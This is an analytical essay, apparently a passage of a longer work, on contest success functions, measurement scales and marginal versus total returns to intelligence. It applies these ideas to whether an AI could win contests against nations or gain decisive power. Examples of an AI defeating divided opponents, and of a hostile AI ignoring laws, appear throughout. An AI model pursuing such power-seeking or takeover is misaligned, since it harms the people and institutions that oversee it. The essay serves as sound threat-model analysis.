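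Yu (2026), in *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts*, notes that this kind of proof works only for contests with at least three contestants and that counterexamples exist for two, so the axioms don't establish the ratio form for a contest between two sides. Being unaffected by scale implies the ratio form only in combination with the other axioms. Cubel and Sanchez-Pages (2016), in *An axiomatization of difference-form contest success functions*, start from a different set of axioms and derive a family of difference forms that can also be unaffected by scale.

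The ratio form also excludes head starts, because a side with no input has no chance. Yu replaces the requirement about scale with a weaker one and obtains scores of the form b + aC^m, where b is the contestant's head start, its score before any effort. This may suit a contest with a government that already controls the police and the courts. With head starts, scaling up everyone's effort changes the odds. In Yu's example, each of three contestants has a score of 1 plus its effort. If their efforts are 2, 1 and 0, the first has a 50% chance. If all efforts double, its chance rises to 56%, because the head starts matter less.

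A more serious problem is that the last two axioms imply that the odds between A and B stay the same when C joins the contest. Suppose two election candidates each have a 50% chance, and a third enters who appeals to exactly the same voters as one of them. The formula counts the newcomer as another equal contestant and gives each candidate a one-third chance. But if the two similar candidates split their supporters, their opponent will probably win. Jia and colleagues report that this assumption seems to fail in many real contests.

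The way opponents combine can matter more than their strength. Suppose an AI has 300 units of input and ten countries have 100 each. If m is 3 and all eleven compete separately, the AI's chance of winning is 27 out of 37, or 73%. If the countries pool their inputs, it is 27 out of 1,027, or less than 3%. When m is 1, the AI's chance is 23% whether or not they pool. A high m therefore helps the AI against divided opponents and hurts it against united ones, and the formula doesn't predict whether they will unite.

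Giving each contestant a single score also rules out cycles. If A's score is higher than B's and B's is higher than C's, then A must be the favourite against C. But cycles can occur when each contestant's style suits it against one opponent and not the other. Suppose A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time and C beats A 70% of the time. By symmetry, the best-fitting scores are all equal, so the formula predicts 50% for every pair and is off by 20 percentage points each time. An AI could similarly be the favourite against an army that depends on computer networks and the underdog against one that uses couriers, even if the first army would beat the second.

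Estimating contestants' scores also requires that they sometimes win. Jia and colleagues explain that if every member of one group has beaten every member of another in every contest, a larger estimated gap between the groups always fits the data better, without limit. A program that has never lost to a human could be 800 Elo points stronger than the best human player, or 8,000. Games against programs of intermediate strength can narrow the range, but only if a single score describes each player's strength against every opponent.

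### Submission without a fight

So far, each side's input has been fixed. In most real contests, the sides choose how much effort to make, and each choice depends on what the other side is likely to do. Hirshleifer assumes that each side wants to maximise its chance of winning (or its share of the prize) multiplied by the prize's value, minus the cost of its effort. He then looks for an equilibrium, in which neither side could do better by changing its effort alone.

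Under the ratio form, both sides always fight in equilibrium, because if neither made any effort, either could raise its chance of winning from 50% to 100% with the slightest effort. The difference form allows peace. If the prize is worth 100 to each side and k is 0.04, the first unit of effort raises a side's chance by about 1 percentage point. That gain is worth about 1 and the effort costs 1, so neither side gains by starting a fight, and each keeps half of the prize.

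Hirshleifer then supposes that the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other, with k still 0.04. In equilibrium, the side that values the prize more makes an effort of 65.8 and the other makes none. Their shares are 0.933 and 0.067. The first side gains 307.4 after subtracting its effort, and the second gains 6.7. If the second side matched its rival's effort, it would raise its share to half, worth 50, and lose about 16 overall. A smaller effort wouldn't benefit it either, because each unit of effort adds at most one unit to its expected winnings.

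The two sides in this example are equally strong and differ only in how much they want the prize, but the same calculation works for a difference in capability. Suppose the prize is worth 100 to both sides, and one side's effort is four times as effective. That side now exerts only 16.5 units of effort, which have the effect of 65.8, and the other side again submits. The shares are still 0.933 and 0.067. A large enough advantage in effectiveness can therefore bring almost the whole prize with little effort and without a fight.

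For comparison, in the ratio form with m = 1, if the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other, they exert efforts of 64 and 16. The side with more at stake has an 80% chance of winning, and the other side still resists, though its expected net gain is only 4.

If hopelessly outmatched sides often give in without fighting, records of battles contain too few very unequal contests and leave out the stronger side's victories without a fight. A count of how often the stronger side won its battles could then understate the value of strength.

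Submission makes sense in Hirshleifer's example because the losing side keeps something. He argues that a country may reasonably surrender even to an enemy it can't appease, since finding and taking everything of value is costly for the victor. People who expected an AI to kill them would have no such reason to give in. Submission in the example also depends on each unit of effort costing the same. If effort becomes more expensive as a side makes more of it, both sides may fight. If the prizes are large but closer in value, Hirshleifer finds no equilibrium with fixed efforts, so at least one side must randomize its effort.

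### Estimates from battles, games and courts

The value of m has to come from data, and it can differ greatly even within warfare. Hwang estimated it at 0.70 for 315 battles in seventeenth-century Europe and at 3.42 for 188 observations from the Second World War. At these values, a side with a 2-to-1 advantage wins 62% of the time in the first case and 91% in the second. The standard errors are large, at 0.12 and 0.68, but not large enough to explain the difference.

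Some of the increase in m may reflect a better measure of strength rather than war becoming more decisive. The seventeenth-century figures are based on numbers of soldiers, while the later ones are based on "combat power", a broader measure compiled by the retired American colonel Trevor Dupuy and his institute. Counting soldiers leaves out much of what makes an army strong, and a poor measure of strength tends to make strength look less important.

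Hwang also estimated a more general formula that includes both the ratio and the difference form as special cases. For the seventeenth-century battles, the result was close to the ratio form and far from the difference form. Hwang couldn't make this comparison with the Second World War data because they contain only ratios.

*Technologies of Conflict* (Jia and Skaperdas, 2011) describes several weaknesses in data of this kind. The historians who scored each army's morale and leadership knew who had won, although one check found little sign that this biased them. Armies also adjust their efforts during a battle. A side clearly winning may hold back its reserves, and a side clearly losing may give up, so the inputs and the result affect each other.

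The finding that seems closest to intelligence comes from a study by Rotte and Schmidt, reported by Jia and Skaperdas, of what helped attackers win battles since 1600. Better leadership raised the attacker's chance of winning by about 45 percentage points, better morale by 27, and better military intelligence, meaning information about the enemy, by 26. Better technology had no clear effect. These figures suggest that good decisions win battles, but historians might rate a general's leadership highly because he won.

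*How does size matter for military success?* (Mildenberger and Pietri, 2018) analyzes 19,229 battles fought in an online virtual world in January 2011. This avoids the problems of historical records because the developer recorded exactly what each side committed. A formula based on the relative difference between the two forces predicted the winners better than the ratio form or either of two difference forms. The players risked only virtual property, though, so they may have accepted fights that real commanders would avoid.

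Jia compared the formulas using games from American professional basketball. He left out games in which one team led by 20 points or more after three quarters, because coaches often rest their best players then, and games from the last weeks of the season, when some teams have little left to play for. The probit fitted best. Stern's study of baseball's 1986 National League season found almost no difference between the probit and the difference form.

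The Pittsburgh arbitration figures allow a rough check of the general approach for litigation. They can't be used to estimate m, because they record only whether each side had a lawyer. If a lawyer multiplies a side's score by a fixed amount, hiring one should multiply the ratio of that side's share to the other's by the same factor whether or not the opponent has a lawyer. When the defendant had no lawyer, plaintiffs received 60% without a lawyer and 82% with one, so the ratio roughly tripled. When only the defendant had a lawyer, plaintiffs received 24%. Tripling that ratio predicts that plaintiffs would receive 49% when both sides had lawyers, but they received 65%. Either plaintiffs' lawyers made more difference against other lawyers than the formula allows, or the cases differed in ways the figures don't show.

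Economists built contest success functions for effort and resources, and none of these studies measured intelligence, so applying the functions to AI requires an assumption about how intelligence changes what those resources achieve. One option is to treat intelligence as a multiplier on the input, as in the submission example. Suppose an AI and its opponent have the same number of units, but better planning makes each of the AI's units as effective as three of its opponent's. The AI would then win 68% of the time with the seventeenth-century value of m and 98% of the time with the value from the Second World War. For a contest fought through cyberattacks or lobbying, both the multiplier and m would have to come from evidence about that kind of contest.

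## How the choice of scale creates or removes diminishing returns

To measure how much an AI gains from being more capable, we need to measure how much more capable it is. Often we know only how models rank, and we can't tell from a ranking alone whether returns diminish.

Suppose four AI models, from least to most capable, complete 40, 60, 70 and 75 of the same 100 tasks. Three capability scales can rank the models in this order and still give different returns. If we score their capability as 1, 2, 3 and 4, returns diminish, because successive points add 20, 10 and 5 tasks. If we score it as 40, 60, 70 and 75, returns are constant, because each point adds one task. If we score it as 0, 10, 12 and 12.5, returns increase, because the gain per point rises from 2 tasks to 5 and then to 10.

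Changing the capability scale can create or remove diminishing returns on any curve that keeps rising. If an outcome equals f(x) when capability is x, we can use f(x) as the capability score, and the outcome then rises in a straight line. If f(x) is positive, using its square root as the score makes the curve steepen, and using its square makes it flatten. A flat stretch is the only exception, because models that complete the same tasks do equally well whatever scores we give them. So anyone who claims that returns to intelligence diminish, and not just that they eventually stop, needs a reason to think that the steps on the scale are equal.

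### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

The psychologist S. S. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, sorted scales by how far we can change their numbers without losing information. The numbers at one extreme serve only as names, like those on football shirts. Each type after that carries more information and allows a stronger claim about returns.

| Scale | Changes that do no harm | Example | What it lets us say about returns |
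|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any renumbering that keeps the order | Hardness of minerals | Whether more capability helps |
| Interval | Multiplying by a positive constant, or adding a constant | Temperature in Celsius | Whether the gain per unit shrinks or grows |
| Ratio | Multiplying by a positive constant | Weight, or a count of eggs | What a doubling brings |

The shape of a curve is meaningful on an interval scale such as Celsius, because converting to Fahrenheit can't bend a straight line. But 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C, because the zero is a convention. By Stevens's test, numbers don't form an interval scale if they would serve their purpose just as well after we squared or cubed them. The outcome measure has to pass the same test, since a nonlinear change to either axis can bend the curve.

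Computing power is measured on a ratio scale, because we can count operations. Returns to it can still diminish per added unit while staying constant per doubling, as they did for the lawyers' hourly fees.

### What an IQ point measures

IQ scores come from ranks, although they look like an interval scale. Test makers give the test to a large sample, put the results in order, and assign scores so that they follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. In a group of 1,000, a person who moves from 100 to 115 rises from 500th to about 159th, and a person who moves from 130 to 145 rises from about 23rd to first. Both gains are 15 points, but we can't tell from the ranks whether the two improvements in ability are the same size.

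We could score wealth the way we score IQ, giving everyone a "wealth quotient" with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The scores would form a bell curve, but the 15 points from 145 to 160 would represent far more money than the 15 points from 100 to 115.

Stevens listed intelligence scales as ordinal, though he thought they were attempts to approximate interval scales. He seems to have remained unsure. A 1959 table, which *S. S. Stevens Revisited* reproduces, lists standard scores (such as IQ) among the interval scales, with a question mark after them.

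IQ scores based on rank also have an upper limit, because there are only so many people to rank. On the bell curve, about one person in 76 billion would have an IQ of 200, and 76 billion is several times the number of people alive. An AI's IQ of 200 or 1,000 therefore can't describe its rank among humans, and must rest on some other assumption about what a point means.

One such assumption is that the chance of answering a question correctly follows an S-curve as ability rises. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses this assumption to put 179 AI models and 38 benchmarks (standard tests) on one scale. Its formula predicts a model's score on a benchmark from the model's capability minus the benchmark's difficulty. Adding the same constant to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does stretching the scale if the slopes of the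 curves shrink to match. The researchers therefore had to choose a zero and a unit, and they took both from a benchmark called WinoGrande. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

This is an interval scale only if we accept the S-curve. If we replace each capability C with e^C and change the formula to take the logarithm first, the predictions are identical, so we can't use test scores to choose between the two scales. But gaps that were equal on the old scale are no longer equal on the new one, where the gap between two strong models is larger than the gap between two weak ones. Ho and colleagues also compared their scale with time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a set success rate, measured by how long the task takes people. Capability rose with the logarithm of the time horizon, so each extra unit of capability multiplied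 the horizon by about 40. The best models had been improving by 0.55 units a year, which is steady progress in capability units but multiplies the time horizon by about 7.6 every year.

### One game-playing program on several axes

Elo ratings, described in the previous section, show how the same results can produce differently shaped curves on different scales. Suppose, for illustration, that each doubling of a program's compute adds 100 Elo points. The table shows how the program does against a fixed opponent rated 2,000 as its compute grows.

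| Compute | Rating | Expected score against the opponent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,600 | 9% |
| 4 | 1,800 | 24% |
| 16 | 2,000 | 50% |
| 64 | 2,200 | 76% |
| 256 | 2,400 | 91% |
| 1,024 | 2,600 | 97% |

The rating is a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of compute, but it flattens sharply when plotted against compute itself. The first 3 extra units of compute add 200 points, and the last 768 also add 200. The expected score follows an S-curve when plotted against the rating, with the largest gains around a rating of 2,000, but it flattens from the start when plotted against compute.

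We can also work out the decisiveness exponent m for compute. Doubling compute multiplies the odds by 2^m. A lead of 100 Elo points multiplies them by 10^(100/400), or about 1.78. Setting these equal gives

m = (100/400) × log2(10) = 0.83

So a program with twice its opponent's compute has odds of 1.78 to 1, or an expected score of 64%. If doubling compute added 120 points instead, m would be almost exactly 1, so the odds would rise nearly in proportion to compute.

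In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) trained programs of many sizes to play Connect Four and Pentago, a game of lining up five pieces on a board whose quarters rotate. In both games, the odds of winning grew more slowly than training compute, with an exponent of 0.55, so doubling compute added about 66 points and gave a 59% score. From another researcher's data on small boards of the game Hex, they calculated an exponent of about 1.3, which means the odds grew faster than compute and a doubling added about 157 points and gave a 71% score. Neumann and Gros don't know why the exponents differ, and suggest that the games or the design of the neural networks might explain it.

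The case for treating points as equal steps is stronger for Elo than for IQ, because a 100-point lead predicts the same score anywhere on the Elo scale. But these predictions hold only if odds multiply. If A has odds of 1.78 to 1 against B, and B has the same odds against C, then A must have odds of 3.16 to 1 against C. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of Elo*, show that a game can have a clear order of players and still break this rule. Suppose player 1 beats each of the others 51% of the time, while player 2 beats player 3 99% of the time. Player 1 is the favourite against both, but if all three play each other equally often, player 2 wins the most games and gets the highest Elo rating.

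Ratings can mislead in practice too. The chess-playing language model in *CHSM8* (2026) had a rating of 1,890, based on games against the engine Stockfish. Two rival models had ratings of 2,001 and 2,021 by the same method, so the *CHSM8* model should have scored about 35% and 32% against them, but it scored 57.5% and 56.1%. The gaps between ratings also depended on the opponents. The best model in the comparison led the next best by 425 points when both had played only Stockfish, and by 243 points when the researchers fitted the ratings to all 64,746 games between the models. The top five models were in the same order under both methods.

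### Compute or its logarithm

Charts of AI progress often put compute on a logarithmic axis, where each step to the right multiplies it by ten. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Scaling Paradox*, an essay for Forethought, that the straight lines on these charts hide severely diminishing returns. His main example is the research that convinced AI companies to build larger models, which measured loss, or roughly how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text. In one of its graphs, halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute. Ord notes that GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as the model before, and that people in most fields would expect a noticeable improvement from 70 times the resources.

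Ord is right about what happens to loss, but low loss isn't valuable in itself. Halving it might make a model slightly more useful or let it do a new kind of job, and the graph doesn't show which. Ord accepts this, writing that the financial value of AI could rise quickly even while the technical measures improve slowly. In Tremlett and Ord (2026), *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, he limits his claim of inefficiency to "most standard metrics".

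A commenter in that thread, Ben West, pointed to charts from OpenAI in which the company's compute and revenue both tripled each year. If the compute caused the revenue, returns in dollars weren't diminishing. Ord thinks it more likely that growing revenue paid for the compute. A few years of both growing together can't settle which explanation is right, but West's example does show that claims about loss and income need separate evidence. Another reply, *thoughts on toby ords ai scaling series*, raises the possibility of thresholds. If a $100,000 query solves an open research problem and a $100 query makes no progress on it, spending a thousand times as much could be worthwhile.

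The same reply points out that logarithmic returns are compatible with rapid progress, because compute keeps getting cheaper and algorithms keep getting better. By its estimates, the compute a dollar buys rises by a factor of about 1.4 a year and algorithmic efficiency by a factor of about 3, or 4.2 combined. In the Elo illustration, that would add about 207 points a year to a program with a fixed budget.

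The opposite approach treats intelligence as the logarithm of compute and training data, so that every tenfold increase counts as one equal step. This scale is attractive because a difference on it predicts the odds in any contest that follows the ratio form, and because benchmark scores look simpler on it. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which scores rise along an S-curve against the logarithm of compute. It proposes that accuracy follows such a curve when a model has to get a whole string of words right to answer a question and its loss falls as a power of compute.

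However, their curve is slightly lopsided and only approximates a symmetrical S-curve, since it is steepest at 37% accuracy rather than 50%. The width of such curves also depends on which questions the test writers choose, because a benchmark that mixes easy and hard questions takes longer to go from 10% to 90%. If we define intelligence as the logarithm of compute, then exponentially more compute produces only steady gains in intelligence by definition, so this isn't evidence of diminishing returns. We would still have to find out what each gain in intelligence achieves.

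Two units of ability can look similar within the human range but give very different results above it. In *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, speculatively guesses that a tenfold increase in effective compute (which counts better algorithms as extra compute) either improves an AI's rank in a profession by a factor of 20 or raises its ability by about 1.2 standard deviations. Redwood then imagines an AI that starts slightly below the best humans in a profession of 2 million people and gets six tenfold increases. If each increase improves its rank by a factor of 20, the AI ends up about as good as the best person from a million such professions. If each increase adds 1.2 standard deviations, it ends up 11 standard deviations above the median, which on a bell curve is the level of the best person from roughly 3 billion trillion such professions.

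Redwood Research prefers standard deviations overall, partly because it expects the best possible AI at the board game Go to easily beat the best player from a billion Earths. But it warns that the range of human ability ends long before 11 standard deviations, so nobody can check what that number would mean.

### Thinking for longer

The choice of unit also affects arguments about whether an AI gains much by thinking longer about a decision. One simple way to use extra thinking time is to generate many independent plans and pick the best. If plan quality follows a bell curve and the AI can tell which plan is best, the best of 10 plans is on average 1.5 standard deviations better than a typical one. The advantage rises to 2.5 standard deviations with 100 plans, 3.2 with 1,000, and 3.9 with 10,000. Each tenfold increase adds less than the one before, so returns measured in standard deviations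 are even worse than logarithmic.

Now suppose that each standard deviation of quality makes a plan worth ten times as much money. The best of 10 plans is then typically worth about 35 times as much as an ordinary plan, and the best of 10,000 about 7,000 times as much. Only the unit of success has changed, not the plans. An AI therefore gets extreme returns only when a few plans are worth vastly more than the rest and it can recognise them in advance. That may be true when choosing which company to found, but probably not when choosing a route to work.

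An AI can also do better than sampling plans at random. If a chess program looks ahead at every possible move, the compute it needs multiplies with each extra move. Ord's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (Forethought, 2025) describes alpha-beta pruning, which skips lines of play that can't affect the choice and so halves the exponent in the compute required. If there are 10 possible moves in each position, a program that can examine a million positions looks 6 moves ahead without pruning and up to 12 with it. Depth still grows only with the logarithm of compute, but twice as fast. This calculation doesn't show how many more games the program wins by looking further ahead.

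### Accuracy, errors and the length of a task

The vertical axis causes just as much trouble. An AI that improves from 99% to 99.9% accuracy has gained less than one percentage point, but it makes a tenth as many mistakes. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, show what this does to long tasks. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and any mistake ruins the task, it completes t steps with probability p^t. The longest task it can finish with a success rate of s is

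H = ln(s) / ln(p)

The table uses a success rate of 50%.

| Accuracy per step | Errors per 10,000 steps | Longest task, in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,000 | about 7 |
| 99% | 100 | about 69 |
| 99.9% | 10 | about 693 |
| 99.99% | 1 | about 6,931 |

Each row of the table multiplies the length of the task by about ten, while the gains in accuracy shrink from 9 percentage points to 0.9 and then 0.09. The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant and that the model never corrects a mistake. Neither assumption held in experiments by Sinha and colleagues, who asked models to keep a running total of numbers that they looked up in a list. Some models became less accurate after seeing their own earlier mistakes, though models that reasoned before answering did not. Even so, the larger models kept going for many more steps, although all but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first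 step.

Whether accuracy or task length is the better measure depends on what the user needs. Fogelson and colleagues compare two software engineers who use AI. One checks the AI's work every few hours and wants each piece to be right, so the benefit stops growing once the success rate reaches 100%. The other wants to hand over the longest possible project, and projects have no obvious maximum length. The first engineer will eventually see little difference between a cheap model and an expensive one, while the second may always notice a difference.

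By one widely used estimate, halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute if nothing else improves. At that rate, going from 99% to 99.9% accuracy would take about 3 million times as much. The first engineer would probably consider that a terrible deal, but the second might pay a lot for a model that can handle projects ten times as long.

This complicates the prediction in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that developers with small budgets will catch up. Fogelson and colleagues, including everyone who wrote that paper, prove that the gap always closes on a measure with an upper limit, provided that both sides' compute keeps growing exponentially, but that it never closes on many measures without a limit. In the Elo illustration, suppose two developers' programs start level with a human expert, and one developer quadruples its compute every year while the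 other doubles it. After ten years, the programs are 2,000 and 1,000 points above the expert. Both score over 99% against the expert, so by that measure the poorer developer has caught up, but the richer developer's program would also score over 99% against the poorer one's.

Measures of safety can mislead in the same way. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of a test that records how often an AI misbehaves. If the rate halves while the damage from each incident triples, the test result improves but the expected damage rises by 50%.

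### What survives relabelling

According to *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996), Stevens's rule was to use only statistics that stay the same when we switch between equally legitimate units, such as inches and centimetres. This standard is demanding for intelligence, because almost any order-preserving scale can seem legitimate, but some facts meet it.

The model in *CHSM8* scored 57.5% against a higher-rated rival, and recalculating the ratings would not change that score. For questions about power, a measured result against a particular opponent is therefore better evidence than one inferred from a gap in ratings.

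A ceiling on performance also remains when the scale changes. In Neumann and Gros's experiments, Connect Four ratings rose steadily with compute, then levelled off as the programs approached perfect play. Plotting compute differently would move where the curve levels off, but it wouldn't let any program beat a perfect player. An upper limit on the measure is weaker evidence of a ceiling. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, yet an AI at 99.99% may still have a great deal to gain on long tasks. To show a real ceiling, we would need to know that further improvement no longer affects the outcome in question.

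Trade-offs in physical units or money also don't depend on the choice of scale, so it helps to ask how many resources an advantage in intelligence can replace. In the Elo illustration, a program needs 16 times its opponent's compute to score 91%, and that remains true without the ratings. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) estimates the capability of AI models on a scale with an arbitrary zero and unit, then builds a price index for AI services that neither choice affects.

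Prices can also show differences that a chart hides. In *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, Ord calculates that OpenAI's o3 model, at its most expensive setting, cost about $3,000 to do a puzzle that an untrained person would do for $3. On the chart's logarithmic axis, the gap between o3 and cheaper models looked modest. Ord was writing in January 2025, and he expected the price of the same performance to fall by a factor of about four every year.

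## Marginal, average and total returns

Once we have chosen an outcome and a scale for capability, we can measure returns in three ways. The *marginal return* is the gain from one more unit of capability at a given level. The *total return* is the gain from one level to another. The *average return* is the total return divided by the number of units between the two levels. People who say that returns to intelligence diminish usually mean the marginal return, but whether an AI could gain decisive power depends on the total return.

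### Three curves

Suppose an agent's capability, x, ranges from 0 to 100, and three formulas give what the agent achieves at three tasks, all in the same unit.

| | ln(1 + x) | 1 − exp(−x) | 0.001x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from the 1st unit | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.001 |
| Gain from the 100th unit | 0.01 | almost 0 | 0.001 |
| Total gain from 0 to 100 | 4.6 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Average gain per unit | 0.046 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
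| Ceiling | none | 1 | none |

The first two curves have falling marginal returns and begin much alike. By x = 5, the second has reached 0.993, and the remaining 95 units add less than 0.01, compared with 2.8 on the first curve. The third curve never flattens, but it gains less over the whole range than either of the others gains from its first unit. It would pass the second curve at x = 1,000 and the first at about x = 9,100, so its constant returns matter only if capability can rise that far.

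Whether falling returns add up to a limited total depends on how fast they fall. If each unit adds half as much as the one before, the total never exceeds twice the first gain. If the gains are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total eventually passes any number, although it takes 12,367 units to pass 10.

The starting point matters too. If the best human experts are at x = 10, an AI that reaches 100 gains another 2.2 on the first curve and less than 0.0001 on the second. Relabelling the capability scale can change the shape of any of these curves, but it doesn't change these gains, because the total return between an expert and a particular AI is the difference between what the two achieve.

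### Two faulty inferences

A common argument against the possibility of AI takeover goes like this:

1. Each further unit of intelligence adds less than the one before.
2. So, at a high enough level, further intelligence adds almost nothing.
3. So no AI could gain decisive power.

The second step doesn't follow from the first, because marginal returns can fall towards a level well above zero. The third doesn't follow from the second, because an AI could gain a great deal before it reaches the flat part of the curve. The argument needs the further premise that the total still to be gained, up to the most capable AI anyone could build, is less than decisive power requires. With that premise, the argument works without the claim that returns diminish.

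Suppose, as a placeholder, that decisive power requires an outcome of 3 on the scale in the table. An agent on the first curve reaches it at x = 19, while an agent on the second never does. If the requirement is 6, the agent on the first curve needs x = 402, which is outside the range. The missing premise can therefore be true either because the outcome has a ceiling or because the required capability is out of reach.

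Mukunda (2026) argues in a Bloomberg column, *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, that returns diminish because learning becomes harder the more one already knows. This is a claim about the marginal return, the gain from the next step. Mukunda also describes how OpenAI's models went from being good at grade-school mathematics to solving the Navier–Stokes problem, open since the 1930s, in about three years. Learning may have become harder at every stage, but the total gain was still enormous.

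The opposite argument is that returns to intelligence don't diminish, so an AI can keep gaining until it takes over. It has a matching gap, because it needs the premise that the total an AI can reach is large enough for decisive power. On the third curve, returns never diminish, but an agent needs x = 3,000 to reach an outcome of 3. Even rising returns can add up to little. If the outcome is 0.00001x², each unit adds more than the last, yet the total at x = 100 is again only 0.1. To conclude that a takeover will happen, and not just that it could, one must also show that the AI would attempt it and that nobody would stop it first.

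Yudkowsky applied the same standard to a related dispute in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017). He wrote that we shouldn't accept invalid arguments that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build ever smarter AI systems, is impossible, even if that conclusion is true.

Total returns to intelligence can also be large without an intelligence explosion. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, reports that almost every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco centres on an explosion, and doubts that this is the right discussion to have. In a footnote to *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei expects "decreasing marginal returns to intelligence" to limit what AI gains by improving itself. Yet in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he says that the same level of AI, the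 "country of geniuses", is what raises concerns for civilisation. These views are consistent if total returns are already large enough to be dangerous before marginal returns become small.

### What limits intelligence, and for how long

To supply its missing premise, the first argument needs a reason to expect low total returns. One possible reason is that intelligence depends on other inputs. An air force needs both planes and pilots, as Amodei points out, so hiring more pilots doesn't help much once it has run out of planes. Economists call such inputs *complements*, and the scarce one is the bottleneck.

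Amodei lists five factors that limit intelligence or complement it. One is the speed of the outside world, since cells and animals grow at their own pace and many experiments must be done in sequence. Another is a lack of data. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Some systems are also too complex or chaotic to predict far ahead. People impose limits through laws, habits and government decisions. Finally, physical laws impose limits, such as how densely transistors can be packed on a chip.

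Amodei expects several of these limits to ease. Scientists could learn from cells in a dish what they now learn from live animals, AI could help build the bigger accelerator physicists need, and governments could improve the rules for clinical trials. The limits set by physical laws won't ease, and chaotic systems will remain almost as hard to predict because small errors grow exponentially. Better measuring tools can still make some complicated systems, such as cells, easier to understand. He therefore expects bottlenecks to severely limit what intelligence can achieve at first, and AI to find more ways around them over time.

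Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, with four years of thinking and six years of waiting for experiments. An AI that thinks infinitely fast shortens this to six years, so development is 1.7 times as fast. If it also invents laboratory methods that cut the waiting to one year, development is ten times as fast. Measuring only the gain from faster thinking would miss most of what intelligence achieved here, because the larger gain came from shortening the wait for experiments, which was the bottleneck.

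Amodei thinks that returns to intelligence are high in biology for a similar reason. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool or technique, accounts for more than half of the field's progress, and that such discoveries could be made ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers. He notes that the same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill, though successful scientists also attract more money and better colleagues. He also notes that biologists had known of CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. Cleverer scientists might have realised this much sooner, but biologists may have needed some of that time for experiments to find out how the system worked.

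The reply *dario amodei machines of loving grace* objects that Amodei stops too early, and questions how anyone could be confident that there are no ways to speed up or circumvent most of these bottlenecks, especially for AI systems much smarter than the ones he describes. Amodei doesn't claim that there are no such ways, so they disagree mainly about how far and how soon AI can ease the bottlenecks.

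Limits that come from people may not constrain an AI seeking power. Amodei says that an aligned AI, one that shares its makers' aims, wouldn't want to break laws or harm anyone. A hostile AI might, so a rule that delays a medicine by five years would slow it down only if somebody could enforce the rule.

### When physical capacity is the bottleneck

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, turn the idea of a bottleneck into a formula. They divide the economy into a physical sector, which acts on the world, and an intelligence sector, which makes those actions more effective. A restaurant needs both a cook and a recipe, and a better recipe doesn't cook the food. Total output is

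Y = [τP^ρ + (1 − τ)I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here P is the output of the physical sector, I is the output of the intelligence sector, and τ (tau) is the weight on the physical sector. The number ρ (rho) describes how easily one output can replace the other. The two are complements if ρ is below 0 and substitutes if it is between 0 and 1.

Kording and Marinescu's main case has τ = 0.2 and ρ = −2/3. Because ρ is negative, I^ρ approaches zero as I grows, and so does the second term in the brackets. Output therefore approaches τ^(1/ρ) × P, or about 11 times P. More intelligence cannot raise output beyond that limit while P stays the same, but doubling P doubles the limit.

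The next table starts from P = I = 1, where output is 1, and raises only intelligence. The first three values of ρ come from the range that Kording and Marinescu test, and the fourth comes from a scenario in which the two sectors are substitutes.

| Intelligence | ρ = −1 | ρ = −2/3 | ρ = −0.1 | ρ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.6 | 4.4 | 6.0 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 4.8 | 8.7 | 33 | 56 |
| 1,000 | 5.0 | 10.5 | 163 | 487 |
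| Ceiling | 5 | 11.2 | about 9.8 million | none |

Marginal returns diminish in every column. In the last column, the gain from each extra unit of intelligence falls from 0.8 to about 0.41 but no lower, so output grows without limit. Output in the first three columns has a ceiling, but the highest ceiling is about two million times the lowest. So if intelligence and physical capacity are complements, we know that a ceiling exists, but not whether it is low enough to matter.

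Kording and Marinescu had no direct measurement of ρ, so they took −2/3 from estimates of how easily American manufacturers replace labour with capital, because they thought capital resembles the physical input and labour resembles the intelligent one. They chose τ = 0.2 for illustration. With the same ρ, the ceiling would be about 32 if τ were 0.1 and about 5 if it were 0.35. The formula also assumes that ρ does not change with the amount of intelligence, but the manufacturing estimates come from factories run by people. If a far more capable AI found new ways to do without physical inputs, ρ would rise.

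They also offer evidence that returns diminish in practice. Among the top 3% of earners, cognitive ability falls slightly as pay rises. Lewis Terman tested two future Nobel prize winners for his study of children with IQs above 140 and rejected both because their scores were too low. Research productivity falls by 8–10% a year as the number of researchers grows. In a 2024 survey, Americans reported time savings from generative AI that amounted to 1.4% across the whole working-age population.

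This is decent evidence about marginal returns, but little of it concerns total returns for an AI far above the human range. Earnings depend on what people want to do as well as what they can do, and hiring more researchers isn't the same as having smarter ones. AI systems were also much weaker when the survey was done than they are now.

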